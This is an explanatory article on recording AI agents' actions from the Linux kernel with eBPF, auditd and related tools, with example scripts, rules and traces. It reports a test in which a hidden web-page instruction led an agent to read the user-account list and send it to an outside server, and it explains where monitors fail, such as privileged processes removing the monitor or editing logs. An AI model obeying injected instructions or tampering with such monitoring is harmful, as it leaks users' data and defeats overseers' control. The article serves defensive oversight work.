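# Recording what AI workloads do from the Linux kernel: eBPF, auditd and seccomp

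## What can the kernel see when an AI agent runs a command?

Kernel-level monitoring is the practice of recording what programs do from inside the core of the operating system, so that the record does not depend on the programs' own reports. Linux administrators have long used it to investigate break-ins and debug slow services. More recently, researchers and security companies have applied it to AI workloads, meaning any process that runs for an AI system: an agent and the commands it starts, a server that answers requests with a model, or a job that trains one. Linux has several facilities for this. eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel once the kernel has checked them, the audit system logs events that match set rules, and seccomp runs a filter on each request a process makes to the kernel.

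### Processes, system calls and containers

The kernel is the part of Linux that controls the hardware and divides it among programs. Everything else runs in user space, where a program can compute in its own memory but cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To use them, it makes a system call. The program puts a number identifying the request, along with the arguments, into the processor's registers and executes an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode. The kernel checks permissions, carries out the request and returns a number. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) counts 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, though an ordinary script uses only a few dozen.

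The kernel keeps its own entry for every process, including a process ID (PID) and a user ID, and a monitor can copy these fields into each event, so the program does not have to identify itself when it makes a system call. Another common field, the short name that tools such as `ps` display, is less reliable than the rest because the process can change it.

When a process opens a file or creates a network socket, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process then uses to refer to that file or socket.

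A new process starts in two steps. An existing process duplicates itself (fork), and the duplicate, called the child, then replaces its program with another (exec). The child gets a new PID and, according to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, copies of all the file descriptors its parent had open.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, typically with its own file tree and process numbering. Namespaces provide this restricted view. The call that creates a process can place it in separate namespaces, according to CS50's copy of the manual page *clone, __clone2, clone3*. Ordinary containers on a host all share one kernel, so a single monitor can cover them all, but it has to work out which events belong to which container.

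The usual label for that is the cgroup, a kernel grouping of processes, and each container normally has its own. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation, states that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a child process starts in its parent's cgroup. An administrator can later move a process to another cgroup. If the administrator delegates part of the cgroup tree to an unprivileged user, that user can move processes within that part but not out of it.

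### One command, call by call

Suppose a user asks an agent for a weekly summary. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the ordinary program that passes text to and from the model and carries out the actions the model asks for. The harness runs `python3 report.py`. The script reads data.csv, writes out.csv and connects to 203.0.113.7 (an address from a block reserved for documentation) on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The calls that matter come in this order, with invented but typical numbers:

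| Call | Arguments | Return value | What a record of it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clone` | what parent and child are to share | 4127 in the parent, 0 in the child | which process started which |
| `execve` | /usr/bin/python3; the words "python3" and "report.py"; the environment | none to the old program if it succeeds | the program and its command line |
| `openat` | data.csv, read-only | descriptor 3 | the file the script opened for reading |
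| `read` | 3, a memory address, a maximum size | number of bytes read | how much came out of the file |
| `openat` | out.csv, write-only, create, truncate | descriptor 4 | the file the script opened for writing |
| `write` | 4, a memory address, a length | number of bytes written | how much went into the file |
| `socket` | IPv4, stream | descriptor 5 | a TCP socket, with no destination yet |
| `connect` | 5, 203.0.113.7, port 443 | 0 | the remote address, and that the connection succeeded |
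| `exit_group` | status 0 | none | that the process ended and reported success |

A real trace of this run would be far longer, because the Python interpreter opens its own libraries and modules before it runs the first line of the script. Many harnesses also start Python through a shell, which adds calls at the start of the trace.

The system call names in a trace can differ from the function names in a program's source code. The GNU C library has long implemented `fork()` by calling `clone`, so a C program that calls `fork()` shows up in the trace as calling `clone`. A process's exit appears as `exit_group` because, according to Linux man-pages (2021), the library uses that call to end all of the process's threads, whereas the raw `exit` call would end only one.

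`execve` is probably the most informative line in the record. It contains the path of the program file and the full list of command-line words. The path is more reliable than the first of those words, which matches the file only by convention, according to Linux man-pages' *EXECVE(2)*. The call also contains the environment, the set of named values that a program receives when it starts. Harnesses often keep API keys there, so a recorder that stores the environment stores those keys too. `execve` does not contain the code in report.py. If the agent wrote the script a moment earlier, the record also includes the calls that created the file, but they give only its name and size, so the code stays unknown unless somebody kept a copy.

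The script passed the relative path "data.csv" to `openat`. Linux man-pages' *openat(2)* specifies that the kernel resolves a relative path against a directory descriptor or the process's working directory, so a monitor needs that directory as well as the argument to distinguish /home/ana/data.csv from /srv/payroll/data.csv. The flags on the second `openat` make the kernel create out.csv if it is missing and truncate it to zero length if it exists. The call returns an ordinary descriptor in both cases, so the record does not show whether the script created a new file or erased the contents of an existing one.

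`read` and `write` identify a file only by its descriptor number, not its name. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* says that the kernel always assigns the lowest free number, so a number can be reused once its file is closed. If the script had closed data.csv before opening out.csv, both files would have been number 3. To link "wrote 2,048 bytes to 3" to out.csv, a monitor has to follow every open and close in the process or look up the descriptor in the kernel at the moment of the call.

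The monitor also has to follow file descriptors from parent to child, because they survive both fork and exec by default. If the agent had run `python3 report.py < data.csv`, with the script reading its standard input, the shell's child process would have opened data.csv before calling `execve` to start Python. Python would then have read the data without opening the file itself, and a monitor that began at the `execve` would have missed the file's name.

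The second argument of `read` and `write` is the address of a buffer in the program's memory. A monitor could copy the buffer's contents, but Houssel and colleagues observe that security telemetry rarely includes them. The usual record therefore shows how many bytes the program read or wrote, but not the data itself.

A `connect` call contains a numeric address and a port. If the script started with a host name, the lookup was separate traffic, and the name does not appear in this call. Many network programs use non-blocking sockets, on which `connect` immediately returns the error EINPROGRESS. The Linux manual page *connect(2)* explains that this means the connection is still in progress and the program has to check the outcome later. A monitor that kept only calls returning 0 would miss these connections, and one that counted every attempt would include some that never succeeded.

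Errors are worth keeping because they show what an agent tried to do and why it failed. When a system call fails, the kernel returns the negative of the error code, so if an agent tries to open a file it has no right to read, a monitor at the end of the call can record -13, for "permission denied". The C library translates this value into the -1 and separate error code that the manual pages describe.

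The combined record shows that a process started by the agent read a known number of bytes from data.csv, wrote some to out.csv and connected to 203.0.113.7. It doesn't show whether any of the data went to that address. The script may have uploaded the data, or it may have fetched an exchange rate. Any sends would appear as further calls on descriptor 5, with byte counts. If the script sent only a 300-byte request after reading a 40-megabyte file, it is unlikely to have uploaded the whole file. But on an encrypted connection the kernel handles only ciphertext, so the calls don't reveal what was sent.

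### The agent's own log

The harness also keeps a log, which may record this command only as "ran report.py". A fuller log would add the script's printed output and the model's stated reason for running it. Neither log would necessarily mention data.csv, out.csv or the connection, because the harness only started the process and waited for it to finish.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an eBPF-based monitoring system for agents and calls the distance between these two views a semantic gap. Logging inside the agent framework captures the model's reasoning and its choice of tool, but not what happens after a shell command starts. A system-level monitor captures what the command does but not the instructions behind it, so it can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. In one test, a hidden instruction on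 a web page led an agent that was supposed to be building a C project to read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events for that task and merged them into 37. Matching such events to the prompt behind them is a separate problem.

Sysdig sells security monitoring for Linux and cloud systems. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the company's early finding that about seven processes are visible from the kernel for every action an agent writes in its log. The announcement gives no sample size or method and does not define "action", although the ratio depends heavily on that definition. The report.py command needs one new process, or two with a shell, while a single logged line that starts a software build can create hundreds. Seven is believable as an average over coding work, but the figure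 comes from a product launch and isn't a reliable guide to other agents.

In the same announcement, Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, says that an agent's own account of its actions is context, not evidence. That seems too strong for most harness logs. The harness is ordinary code and usually records the command it was asked to run, whatever the model later claims, so the log is decent evidence of the request. It is poor evidence of what happened after the process started, which kernel events record.

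### Agents, model servers and training jobs

How useful a kernel record is depends on the workload. A model server loads its weights from a few large files when it starts, then accepts connections, reads requests and writes answers, often for weeks. A training job reads batches of data, exchanges results with other machines and periodically saves a copy of the model. Both do most of their arithmetic on accelerators such as GPUs, and the arithmetic itself makes no calls that the kernel can see. The activity that the kernel does see is repetitive, and an operator can list much of it in advance, including the directories, ports and few programs the workload uses. A model server that suddenly starts a shell is suspicious even without other evidence.

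Nobody can write such a list for a tool-using agent, because the model composes the commands while it runs. The same request can lead to `python3 report.py` one day and a chain of shell tools the next. Sysdig makes this argument about its own earlier products, which learn a program's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. ARMO, another security vendor, compares agents with a Java application that uses a predictable set of around 120 system calls. An operator can observe the application for a while and then forbid all other calls. ARMO argues that a profile built this way for an agent may block legitimate work a day later because the prompt has changed.

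Both companies sell products for agents and have an interest in the contrast, but Zheng and colleagues, who are researchers, reach a similar conclusion. In their example, a rule that watches only `git` commands fails when the agent gets the same result with `curl` and `bash`. AgentSight follows process creation from the agent downwards and keeps the events from the agent and its descendants, so nobody has to guess the commands beforehand.

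Like report.py, nearly every networked program makes the calls in the table, and a list of permitted calls that lets Python do its job also lets a Python script steal data. The difference is in the arguments, such as which file is opened and which address is contacted, and these change from one prompt to the next. The problem is smaller if the operator gives the agent less freedom, because an agent that can only invoke two or three fixed tools behaves much more like a server than an agent with a shell does.

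### What monitoring takes on trust

Work in this area usually assumes that the kernel is sound, that the collector (the user-space program that receives and stores the events) records them accurately and has not been tampered with, and that the workload has no administrator rights on the machine. Within those limits, the workload may be arbitrarily malicious.

The last condition is especially important. Houssel and colleagues point out that, by default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs or kernel modules. The same privileges let an intruder remove the monitor, stop the collector or edit the stored log. Sysdig's claim to keep a record that a rogue agent "cannot tamper with" therefore holds only while the agent lacks those privileges, and so does Zheng and colleagues' description of the kernel boundary as tamper-proof. For an agent in a container, the privileges that matter are those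 on the host, since a process can appear as the administrator inside its container without having that power outside it. An agent on a developer's laptop that can use `sudo` without a password does not meet the condition.

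## How does an eBPF program record file opens, writes and connections?

The technique of running a monitor's code inside the kernel comes from networking. McCanne and Jacobson (1993), in *The BSD Packet Filter*, trace it to the CMU/Stanford Packet Filter, completed in 1980, which put an interpreter for small filter programs into the Unix kernel. The kernel could then discard unwanted packets itself instead of copying them all to a program in user space. McCanne and Jacobson's faster successor, described in December 1992, used a filter language better suited to the processors of the time. It also filtered each packet where it already lay in memory, so the kernel copied only the packets that passed. It took about 5 microseconds to reject a large packet, compared with about 450 for Sun's existing facility, which also filtered in the kernel but copied every packet first.

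The BSD filter could do little more than compare fields in a packet. eBPF, which arrived in Linux 3.18 in December 2014, has eleven 64-bit registers, can call selected kernel functions and can run at many points outside the network code. The name stands for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", and Houssel and colleagues describe eBPF as a generalisation of the older filter. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024) call this a misconception in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*. They say the older design had no influence on eBPF and the developers took the name only because it was familiar. Either way, a monitor built on eBPF works like the packet filter. The user supplies a small program, the kernel runs it on each event, and only the selected data reaches user space.

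### From source code to a running program

Developers usually write the eBPF part of a monitor in a restricted form of C. The clang compiler turns this into bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine rather than a particular processor.

A monitor often has to read the kernel's own data structures, and their layout changes between versions. A program compiled with the field positions of one kernel could read the wrong bytes on another. Modern kernels carry a description of their own types, called BTF (BPF Type Format). The compiled program refers to fields by name, and the loader, usually the libbpf library, looks up their positions on the running kernel. The program then works even if a field has moved, but it can still break if it depends on a function that kernel developers have renamed or removed.

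The loader then passes the bytecode to the kernel with the `bpf` system call, and a component called the verifier accepts or rejects it. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first examines the possible routes through the program and rejects it if any instructions are unreachable. It then simulates the instructions along each route and tracks what kind of value every register and stack slot holds. At the start, only one register holds data the program can read, a pointer to information about the event. If the program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the result as a plain number that the program can't use as an address.

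The verifier also tracks the range of values each number can have. For example, it lets a program copy a file name of *n* bytes into a 256-byte field only if an earlier check on the same path guarantees that *n* is at most 256. A table lookup may find nothing, so the program must also check that it found something before using the result.

Every program must also end. According to Gbadamosi and colleagues, whose account runs to Linux 6.7, the verifier rejects infinite loops and loops whose end it cannot establish. The documentation still describes the first step as ruling out all loops, which was true of early kernels. The verifier also limits how many instructions it will explore, so it can reject a large program with many branches even if that program would have finished. To save work, it skips a path when it has already accepted a more general case at the same instruction.

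These rules limit what a monitor can record. The eBPF-based collector described in *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) records at most 32 arguments and environment variables for each `execve` because the verifier rejected programs that recorded more. A long shell script passed as a single argument counts as one towards that limit, but a command with a hundred file names exceeds it.

A program that passes the verifier should not crash or hang the kernel, but its records can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, it might store the wrong argument, or watch `openat` but not the newer call `openat2`.

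After the verifier approves the bytecode, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into the processor's own instructions, mostly one for one. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that the verifier checks the bytecode, not the translation, so a fault in the JIT compiler can make the machine do something the verifier never approved.

The program still does nothing until the loader attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where monitoring code can run. The loader does this with another `bpf` call, which creates a link between the program and the hook and returns a file descriptor for the link. When the last descriptor for the link closes, the kernel detaches the program. If the collector crashes, recording can therefore stop, unless the collector has pinned the link by giving it a name in a special file system. With a pinned link, the program keeps running after the crash, but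 its records soon fill the buffer because no collector is reading them.

### What happens at each event

When a process reaches the hook, the kernel runs the eBPF program before continuing with the request. The process that made the request is still the current one, so the program can call helper functions to get its PID, user ID, cgroup ID and short name. The process waits while the program runs, and this wait causes most of the slowdown from recording.

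An eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack, which does not persist between runs. Anything it needs later goes into a map, a table in kernel memory that both eBPF programs and the collector can use. The collector can write settings into a map, such as the ID of the cgroup to watch, for the program to look up at each event. Some maps have a separate copy for each processor core, so the cores don't have to coordinate access.

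Finished records usually reach the collector through a ring buffer, a queue in shared memory that all cores use. The older mechanism, the perf buffer, had a separate queue for each core. If a process forked on one core and its child called `execve` on another, the collector could receive the `execve` record before the fork record. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* gives two reasons for the shared queue, which are that it keeps events in order and uses memory more efficiently.

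The program reserves space in the ring buffer, fills in the record and commits it. The collector receives records in the order their space was reserved, so a record that is slow to finish can hold up later ones. The verifier rejects a program that might reserve space and then neither commit nor discard it. The size of each reservation must be fixed in advance, which is awkward for file names. For records of varying length, the program can build the record elsewhere and copy it into the buffer, though this adds a copying step. If the buffer is full, the reservation fails at once and the kernel carries on with the process's request, so the event goes unrecorded.

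### Four kinds of hook

A monitor can use four main kinds of hook to record files, processes and connections. The descriptions and kernel versions below follow Houssel and colleagues.

| Hook | How the kernel attaches the program | What the program sees | Stability across kernels | Earliest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | It replaces a do-nothing instruction at a fixed point with a call to a general dispatcher, which copies the event's fields for each program | Fields chosen by kernel developers, including system call arguments at entry and results at exit | High | 4.7 |
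| kprobe | It replaces an instruction in a kernel function with an interrupt | Arguments or return value of almost any kernel function | Low, because internal functions can change | 4.1 |
| fentry, fexit | It turns a do-nothing instruction at the start of a function into a jump to code generated for that program | Arguments and return value of kernel functions, taken directly from registers | Low, because internal functions can change | 5.5 |
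| LSM hook | It uses the same kind of jump, at the points where the kernel consults its security modules | The file, socket or process on which the kernel is about to act | Better than for internal functions | 5.7, or 6.0 for a single cgroup |

These version requirements now exclude few machines. The only kernels older than 6.0 that still receive long-term support from the kernel developers are 5.10 and 5.15, and support for both ends in December 2026. Some enterprise distributions maintain their own older kernels for longer.

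Hooks differ in the information they provide. When report.py opens data.csv, a tracepoint at the start of `openat` provides the relative path exactly as the script gave it. The LSM hook for opening a file runs after the kernel has found the file, so the eBPF program receives the file itself, with any relative path or symbolic link already resolved. The LSM hook doesn't identify the system call that triggered it, because several calls can pass through the same check.

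Linux distributors can leave eBPF's access to LSM hooks switched off. Sekar and colleagues reported in 2024 that Ubuntu did so, and they limited their collector to tracepoints so that it would run on unmodified systems. They guessed that Ubuntu did this because an LSM program can block operations as well as observe them, so a mistake in one can do more damage. Houssel and colleagues ran LSM programs on Debian 12. Defaults can change with any release, but the file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` lists a machine's active modules, and LSM programs run only if that list includes `bpf`. If the distributor compiled the feature in but left it off the list, the administrator can add it with the `lsm=` boot parameter. That parameter replaces the whole list, so the new value has to repeat the existing modules, or the machine will start without protections such as AppArmor.

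### Arguments at entry, results at exit

At the start of `openat`, a monitor can read the path and flags, but the result is not yet available. The exit tracepoint provides the return value, either a file descriptor such as 3 or an error code such as -13, but not the path. A monitor that uses tracepoints therefore needs two programs for each system call. The entry program saves the arguments in a map, and the exit program retrieves them, adds the result and sends the combined record. The map uses the thread ID as its key because two threads of one process can be inside `openat` at once.

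The following script does this for three of report.py's calls. It is written for bpftrace, a tool that turns short scripts into eBPF programs, loads them and prints the output. The script needs administrator rights, and the harness must already have put the agent's commands into a cgroup named "agent".

```
// openat, entry: keep the address of the path
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_openat
/cgroup == cgroupid("/sys/fs/cgroup/agent")/
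{
  @path[tid] = args.filename;
}

// openat, exit: print path and result, then clear the entry
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_exit_openat
/@path[tid]/
{
  printf("%d openat %s = %d\n", pid, str(@path[tid]), args.ret);
  delete(@path[tid]);
}

// write: adding 1 keeps descriptor 0 distinct from "no entry"
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_write
/cgroup == cgroupid("/sys/fs/cgroup/agent")/
{
  @fd[tid] = args.fd + 1;
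}

tracepoint:syscalls:sys_exit_write
/@fd[tid]/
{
  printf("%d write fd %d = %d\n", pid, @fd[tid] - 1, args.ret);
  delete(@fd[tid]);
}

// connect: this version handles IPv4 addresses only
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_connect
/cgroup == cgroupid("/sys/fs/cgroup/agent")/
{
  @addr[tid] = args.uservaddr;
}

tracepoint:syscalls:sys_exit_connect
/@addr[tid]/
{
  $a = (struct sockaddr_in *)@addr[tid];
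  printf("%d connect %s port %d = %d\n", pid,
         ntop($a->sin_addr.s_addr), bswap($a->sin_port), args.ret);
  delete(@addr[tid]);
}
```

Names that start with `@` are maps, and the condition between slashes decides whether the block runs. For report.py the output would look like this, with invented numbers and most of the Python interpreter's own file opens left out:

```
4127 openat /etc/ld.so.cache = 3
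4127 openat /home/ana/report.py = 3
4127 openat data.csv = 3
4127 openat out.csv = 4
4127 write fd 4 = 2048
4127 connect 203.0.113.7 port 443 = 0
```

Descriptor 3 appears three times because Python closed each of the first two files before it opened the next. If the script had set a timeout on its connection, Python would have used a non-blocking socket and the last line would have ended in -115, the code for a connection in progress.

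The example is too simple for production. It ignores related calls such as `openat2`, `writev` and `sendto`. It also saves only the path's address at entry and reads the path itself from the process's memory at exit, so the process could have changed the path in between.

Saved entries can also pile up, because a process that dies in the middle of a call never reaches the exit program. Sekar and colleagues point to a type of map that discards its least recently used entries when it needs room. If the map is too small, it could also discard the arguments of a slow call that hasn't finished. Their collector combines entry and exit into one record for frequent calls. For calls with serious security consequences, such as `execve` and `kill`, it sends the entry record immediately, so the evidence leaves kernel memory sooner.

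Some other exit hooks do provide the arguments. An fexit program, for example, receives the function's original arguments along with its return value, so a single attachment can be enough. Houssel and colleagues nevertheless attached their tracing programs at both function entry and exit.

An LSM hook needs only one program for a different reason. The kernel calls its security modules in turn and stops at the first refusal. If the eBPF program is last, it runs only when every earlier module has allowed the operation, so no second program is needed to learn the verdict. In Houssel and colleagues' file test, which created 50,000 files and later reopened each of them, the LSM program ran 50,000 times, once per creation. Programs on the system calls ran 200,000 times to find the same creations, because they had to inspect all 100,000 opens at both entry and exit.

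However, this verdict shows only whether the call was allowed, not whether it succeeded. The LSM hook for `connect` runs before the kernel has contacted the remote machine, so an allowed connection may still time out. The hook for writes also runs before the kernel has written anything, and it receives the open file but not the number of bytes. Failed attempts are often missing too. If an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, or one its user ID can't read, the kernel normally returns an error before it reaches the LSM hook for opening files.

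Houssel and colleagues prefer LSM hooks because they want to build provenance graphs, which show how processes, files and connections affected one another and should contain only events that happened. They acknowledge that blocked attempts are valuable for other kinds of monitoring, which probably include oversight of an agent. An operator who wants failed attempts and byte counts as well as reliable file names will likely need both system-call hooks and LSM hooks.

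Even an LSM program that only records has to return the right value. For a program that covers the whole machine, 0 allows the operation and an error code refuses it. For a program attached to one cgroup, 0 refuses and 1 allows, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*. If someone moves a recording program to a cgroup and leaves its return value at 0, it can start blocking the agent's operations.

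### From a descriptor to a path

In the sample output, the `write` line contains "fd 4" instead of "out.csv" because the kernel looked up the path and checked the permissions only once, when the script opened the file. After that, it uses the number to find the file's entry in the process's table of open files. A monitor can recover the name in several ways.

One way to find which file a descriptor refers to is to rebuild the process's descriptor table from the record by following every open and close. Sekar and colleagues therefore log reads and writes as well as the calls that create or alter descriptors, including `dup` (which copies a descriptor), `pipe`, `socket`, `accept` and `close`. The collector also has to copy the table when a process forks, and drop any descriptors marked to close when the process calls `execve`. This method adds no extra work in the kernel, but it depends on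 a complete record. If the collector misses one `close` and the next `openat`, it attributes every later write on that descriptor number to the wrong file.

The eBPF program can instead look up the descriptor during the call. It follows pointers from the current process to its table of open files, and from there to the kernel's record of the file. This method doesn't rely on earlier events, so it works for processes that were already running when monitoring began. A program attached deeper in the kernel, for example to the internal function `vfs_write` or to an LSM hook for file access, receives the file record directly and doesn't need these steps.

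The file record doesn't contain the path as a single string. The program has to collect the name of each directory up to the root, in a loop that the verifier can accept, so a very deep path may be cut short. A kernel helper function can assemble the path, but only some hooks can use it. Containers add another difficulty because the same file can be /work/out.csv inside the container and have a much longer path on the host. Houssel and colleagues describe ConProv, a research system designed partly to fix unreliable paths inside containers.

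A collector can also read `/proc/4127/fd/4`, a link to whatever descriptor 4 of process 4127 currently refers to. This is useful for filling in the table when monitoring starts, but unreliable afterwards, because a short script may finish or reuse the descriptor number before the collector reads the link.

If a file's identity matters more than its exact name, the monitor can record the device and inode numbers, which identify the file and stay the same when the agent renames it. A file system can reuse an inode number after a file is deleted, so it is safest to record the time as well.

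### Where to discard unwanted events

A busy server produces many events unrelated to the agent. A monitor can exclude them before the eBPF program runs, inside the program, or later in the collector.

Attaching only to the relevant hooks filters out some events before any program runs. Since Linux 6.0, a monitor can also attach an LSM program to a single cgroup, which the other three kinds of hook don't allow. The loader opens the cgroup's directory under `/sys/fs/cgroup` and uses the resulting file descriptor to create the link. The kernel then runs the program only for processes in that cgroup. This covers the commands that an agent launches, because child processes start in their parent's cgroup.

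With the others, the program can compare the current cgroup ID with the target ID and stop if they differ. The bpftrace script does this in its entry conditions. The comparison is quick, but the kernel still runs the program for every matching event on the machine. A plain comparison also misses processes in cgroups nested below the chosen one, which can matter if the agent starts its own containers.

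Filtering in the collector is the most flexible method because all the records are still available when somebody decides which are relevant, but the kernel has to produce and deliver every one. To compare the three methods, Houssel and colleagues ran two copies of the same container and traced only one. With cgroup attachment, the program ran and wrote records only for the traced copy. With filtering inside the program, it ran for both copies but wrote records only for the traced one. With filtering in the collector, it ran and wrote records for both, which doubled the number of records written. The slowdown increased in the same order, by amounts that depended on the workload. McCanne and Jacobson had reached a similar conclusion about packets, that it is better to filter them early and in place.

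It is safer to filter an agent's events early by process or container than by behaviour, because an operator usually knows in advance which cgroup the agent runs in but not which files or commands will matter.

### Falco, Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon

Most operators use an existing tool instead of writing their own eBPF programs. Four widely used open-source tools are Sysdig's tracing tool, Falco, Tracee and Tetragon. Sysdig also started Falco, which is built on the same capture libraries as the tracing tool.

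| Tool | Main hooks | Where it narrows the record | How the user states what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | fentry-type programs for system calls; these and tracepoints for other kernel events | Mostly in the collector, by event fields such as container | Filter expressions over recorded events |
| Falco | Based on the same capture libraries as Sysdig | Mostly in the collector, where it evaluates its rules | YAML rules that raise an alert when a condition holds |
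| Tracee | LSM hooks, kprobes, fentry-type programs and tracepoints | Inside the kernel, by process, program file, user, cgroup, container or pod | A choice of predefined events and attack signatures |
| Tetragon | LSM hooks, kprobes, tracepoints and hooks in user programs | Inside the kernel, including by function argument, with further filtering afterwards | YAML policies that name the hooks and conditions |

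The details on Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon come mainly from Houssel and colleagues. All three can link events to containers. Tracee and Tetragon also record events from Kubernetes, a system that runs containers, in groups called pods, across many machines.

Suppose an operator wants an alert whenever the agent opens a file under /srv/payroll. A Falco rule would match open events whose path is under that directory and whose process is in the agent's container. The kernel sends open events to user space, where Falco tests each one against the rule. Sysdig could apply a similar condition to a saved recording weeks later. The rule's author needs to know the names of event fields but not how the kernel works internally.

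A Tetragon policy can instead specify the LSM hook for file access and the directory to match, so that the kernel filters the events and sends only the matches. Tetragon can also enforce a policy, for example by killing the process. However, the policy's author has to choose the right hook, and a policy that specifies an internal kernel function may need changes after a kernel upgrade.

Writing rules takes less work in Tracee than in Tetragon, because Tracee's developers have already combined low-level hooks into events with recognisable meanings, such as the loading of a kernel module. Houssel and colleagues found that Tracee's attack signatures refer to 19 system calls and Falco's to 41. These counts are a poor measure of which tool detects more, since Tracee also uses many hooks that are not system calls.

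A narrow Tetragon policy works well for monitoring a short list of forbidden files or addresses, and it produces little data. It is poorly suited to reconstructing an agent's whole session. If the policy covers only /srv/payroll, it doesn't record a script copying a password file from somewhere else, and nobody can recover that event afterwards. A broad Sysdig recording would probably include it, if the collector kept up with the load.

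## How does auditd record the same events?

The Linux audit system was part of the kernel long before eBPF, and it doesn't require anyone to write or load a program. An administrator gives the kernel a list of rules, and the kernel produces a text record of each system call that matches one. A daemon called auditd saves the records to disk, normally in `/var/log/audit/audit.log`, and people often use its name for the whole system.

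### From system call to log file

In *audit.c*, the kernel source file that links the audit system to user space, Faith describes a design that delays work until a record is needed. When a process makes a system call, the kernel keeps a small audit context for it. During the call, the kernel saves the file names it receives and the inode of each file it finds.

The kernel checks each system call against the audit rules as the call ends. By then it has the arguments, the return value and the files involved, so it doesn't need to pair entry and exit events, which the bpftrace script had to do. The file name is also more reliable than in that script because it comes from the kernel's own copy, which the process can't change during the call.

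If a rule matches, the kernel writes the records into a queue in its own memory. A kernel thread called kauditd empties the queue and sends each record to auditd over a netlink socket, a type of socket that carries messages between the kernel and user-space programs. *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) points out that these last stages run independently of the process that made the call. The process normally continues as soon as its records are in the queue. The queue can overflow if calls produce records faster than kauditd and auditd can save them.

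Only one program at a time can register as the audit daemon, and the kernel refuses a replacement while the current one is working. osquery, an open-source tool that presents a machine's state as database tables, can take auditd's place. According to its documentation, users should switch auditd off first. Other programs can still receive copies of the audit records through a separate read-only channel, as the systemd journal does.

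If auditd stops, kauditd prints the records to the kernel's general log, which is rate-limited. kauditd also holds the records until auditd restarts, but only if the machine booted with `audit=1`. Otherwise it discards them, and Faith's code does not add them to the count of lost records.

### Rules for an account that runs agents

Suppose ana's account has user ID 1001 and exists only to run agents. With the rules in the following file, auditd records the programs the agents start, the files they open and the connections they attempt. The rules also set a watch on a file of cloud credentials.

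```
# clear old rules, set the queue length and failure mode
-D
-b 8192
-f 1

# anyone who opens or alters the credentials file
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/ana/.aws/credentials -F perm=rwa -F key=agent-cred

# activity that began with a login to ana's account
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid=1001 -F key=agent-exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S open,openat,openat2 -F auid=1001 -F key=agent-open
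-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F auid=1001 -F key=agent-net

# lock the configuration until the next reboot
-e 2
```

The meanings below come from Ubuntu's manual page for `auditctl`, the program that loads the rules, and from Grubb (2023), in *audit.rules(7)*.

| Part of a rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `-a always,exit` | Add the rule to the end of the list that the kernel checks when a call ends, and record every match. `never` suppresses matches instead |
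| `-F arch=b64` | Use the 64-bit table of system call numbers |
| `-S execve,execveat` | Match any of these calls |
| `-F auid=1001` | Match processes whose login identifier is 1001 |
| `-F path=...` | Match one file. `dir=` matches a whole directory tree, down to any other file system mounted inside it |
| `-F perm=rwa` | Match calls that open the file for reading (r) or writing (w), or change its attributes (a). `x` would match execution |
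| `-F key=...` | Put this label, of up to 31 bytes, into the record so that investigators can search for it |

A rule matches a call only if the call meets all of the rule's conditions, and the kernel applies the first rule that matches. The credentials rule comes first because a call that opens that file also matches the general rule for opens. If the order were reversed, the record of that call would be labeled `agent-open`, like thousands of harmless opens.

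For reads and writes, the kernel checks the `perm` field against the flags passed to `openat`, because recording every `read` and `write` call would overwhelm the log. A match on "r" therefore means that a process opened the file for reading, whether or not it then read anything.

These rules miss 32-bit programs, which use different system call numbers, so administrators usually add a second copy of each rule with `arch=b32`. If a rule leaves out `arch`, the kernel applies the 64-bit number to both the 32-bit and 64-bit system call tables and may record the wrong call. File opens made through io_uring, a way to submit requests to the kernel in batches, need rules on a separate list, for example `-a always,io_uring -S openat,openat2 -F key=agent-open`.

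Many published rule files, including examples from the log-search vendor Elastic, use an older syntax for watches that begins with `-w`. It still works, but the manual pages now list it as deprecated because it slows the system.

Another problem is that many distributions install a default rule, `-a never,task`, which exempts every new process from the other rules to avoid the overhead of auditing. The `-D` at the top of the file deletes this rule, but the kernel applies task rules only when it creates a process. A harness that started before the deletion therefore stays exempt until it restarts, although the other rules do apply to commands it launches afterwards.

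### The records report.py leaves behind

With these rules, `python3 report.py` would produce records like the following. The numbers are invented, dots mark omitted fields, and the interpreter's own file opens are left out.

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791360000.412:8841): arch=c000003e syscall=59 success=yes exit=0 ... items=2 ppid=4101 pid=4127 auid=1001 uid=1001 ... ses=12 comm="python3" exe="/usr/bin/python3.13" key="agent-exec"
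type=EXECVE msg=audit(1791360000.412:8841): argc=2 a0="python3" a1="report.py"
type=CWD msg=audit(1791360000.412:8841): cwd="/home/ana"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791360000.412:8841): item=0 name="/usr/bin/python3" inode=262411 dev=08:02 ... nametype=NORMAL
type=PATH msg=audit(1791360000.412:8841): item=1 name="/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2" inode=262890 dev=08:02 ... nametype=NORMAL

type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791360000.447:8902): ... syscall=257 success=yes exit=3 a0=ffffff9c a1=7f3a90c41e50 a2=80000 a3=0 items=1 ... key="agent-open"
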